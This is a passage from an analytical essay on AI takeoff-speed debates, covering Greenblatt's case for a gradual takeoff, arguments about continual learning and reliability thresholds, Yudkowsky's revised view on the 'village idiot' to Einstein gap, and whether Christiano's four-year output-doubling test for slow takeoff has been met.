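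### What language models can teach about later paradigms

Greenblatt expects a fairly gradual takeoff, lasting from six months to a few years and possibly a decade, and he doesn't think this depends much on language models reaching AGI. One of his reasons is that language models are also evidence about how fast a later paradigm would progress. His other reasons are that developers will probably use a lot of compute when they first reach each new ability and that, as Christiano points out, a worse version comes before a good one.

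His claim about later paradigms is reasonable for methods that share the causes of language models' smooth progress, such as the need for many expensive chips. It is weaker for a method that needs few chips or starts from nothing.

A commenter objected that much of language models' success so far has come on tasks that don't require keeping track of much over a long time. Each language model tends to make mistakes at a fixed rate, and the rate falls only when developers train a new model, whereas a person who fails at a step of a job often improves with repeated attempts. A paradigm in which AI systems could learn on the job might therefore improve in a way that language models never did. The commenter expected takeoff to be somewhat faster under such a paradigm, though memory and continual learning would probably start out bad and improve gradually.

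Even if AI improves gradually, it might become useful quite suddenly. The commenter cited an argument about jobs where mistakes are expensive and people have to check the AI's work. As the AI improves, the cost of the job falls towards the cost of checking and stays there. Once the AI is reliable enough to need no checking, the cost drops almost to zero. This could happen with language models too, which is a reason for caution about any forecast based on revenue, with or without a new paradigm.

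Yudkowsky argued more generally to Ngo that complicated systems usually contain some thresholds as well as some smooth relationships, and that people imagine the whole future of AI as one smooth curve only because they don't yet know the details. Ngo answered that people would do whatever AI couldn't, which would soften the effect of any threshold. That has worked well with language models, and it would also work with a new paradigm if its early versions were useful.

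The record has changed Yudkowsky's mind about one related prediction, that AI would pass quickly from the apparent level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. In 2021 he said the gap seemed a little wider than he had thought, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. He has since agreed that he was wrong about how long AI would take to cross the gap. This evidence is about the middle of the human range, and most of it comes from systems that learned by imitating people in that range.

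### Whether takeoff has begun

Some people see the years since GPT-2 as the start of the slow takeoff Christiano predicted. Others reply that, by his own test, there has been no takeoff to observe yet. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, and AI's effect on total growth is still hard to see. Christiano also expected AI that could raise growth to about 50% a year to exist for years before AI that could raise it to 100%. If takeoff hasn't started, the seven years of smooth progress show how AI develops before takeoff, and people are extrapolating from that to takeoff itself.

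A participant in one of these discussions argued that takeoff has begun in a form nobody modelled. Language models are better than most people at some things and much worse at others, and they already speed up programming and mathematics, whereas people used to picture AI reaching general human ability and then moving beyond it. Someone who accepts this argument can count the recent record as evidence about takeoff, but only by replacing Christiano's test with a definition chosen after seeing the results.

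Rapid progress can make a fast takeoff more likely by Christiano's test. Suppose superintelligence doubles world output during 2031. For takeoff to count as slow, output must already have doubled over four years ending no later than the start of 2031. Growth would have to average 19% a year from the beginning of 2027, compared with about 3% now. One forecaster, who expects superintelligence within a few years, said that recent progress had made him more confident of a fast takeoff for this reason. Language models could continue exactly on trend and still leave too little time for a four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts.
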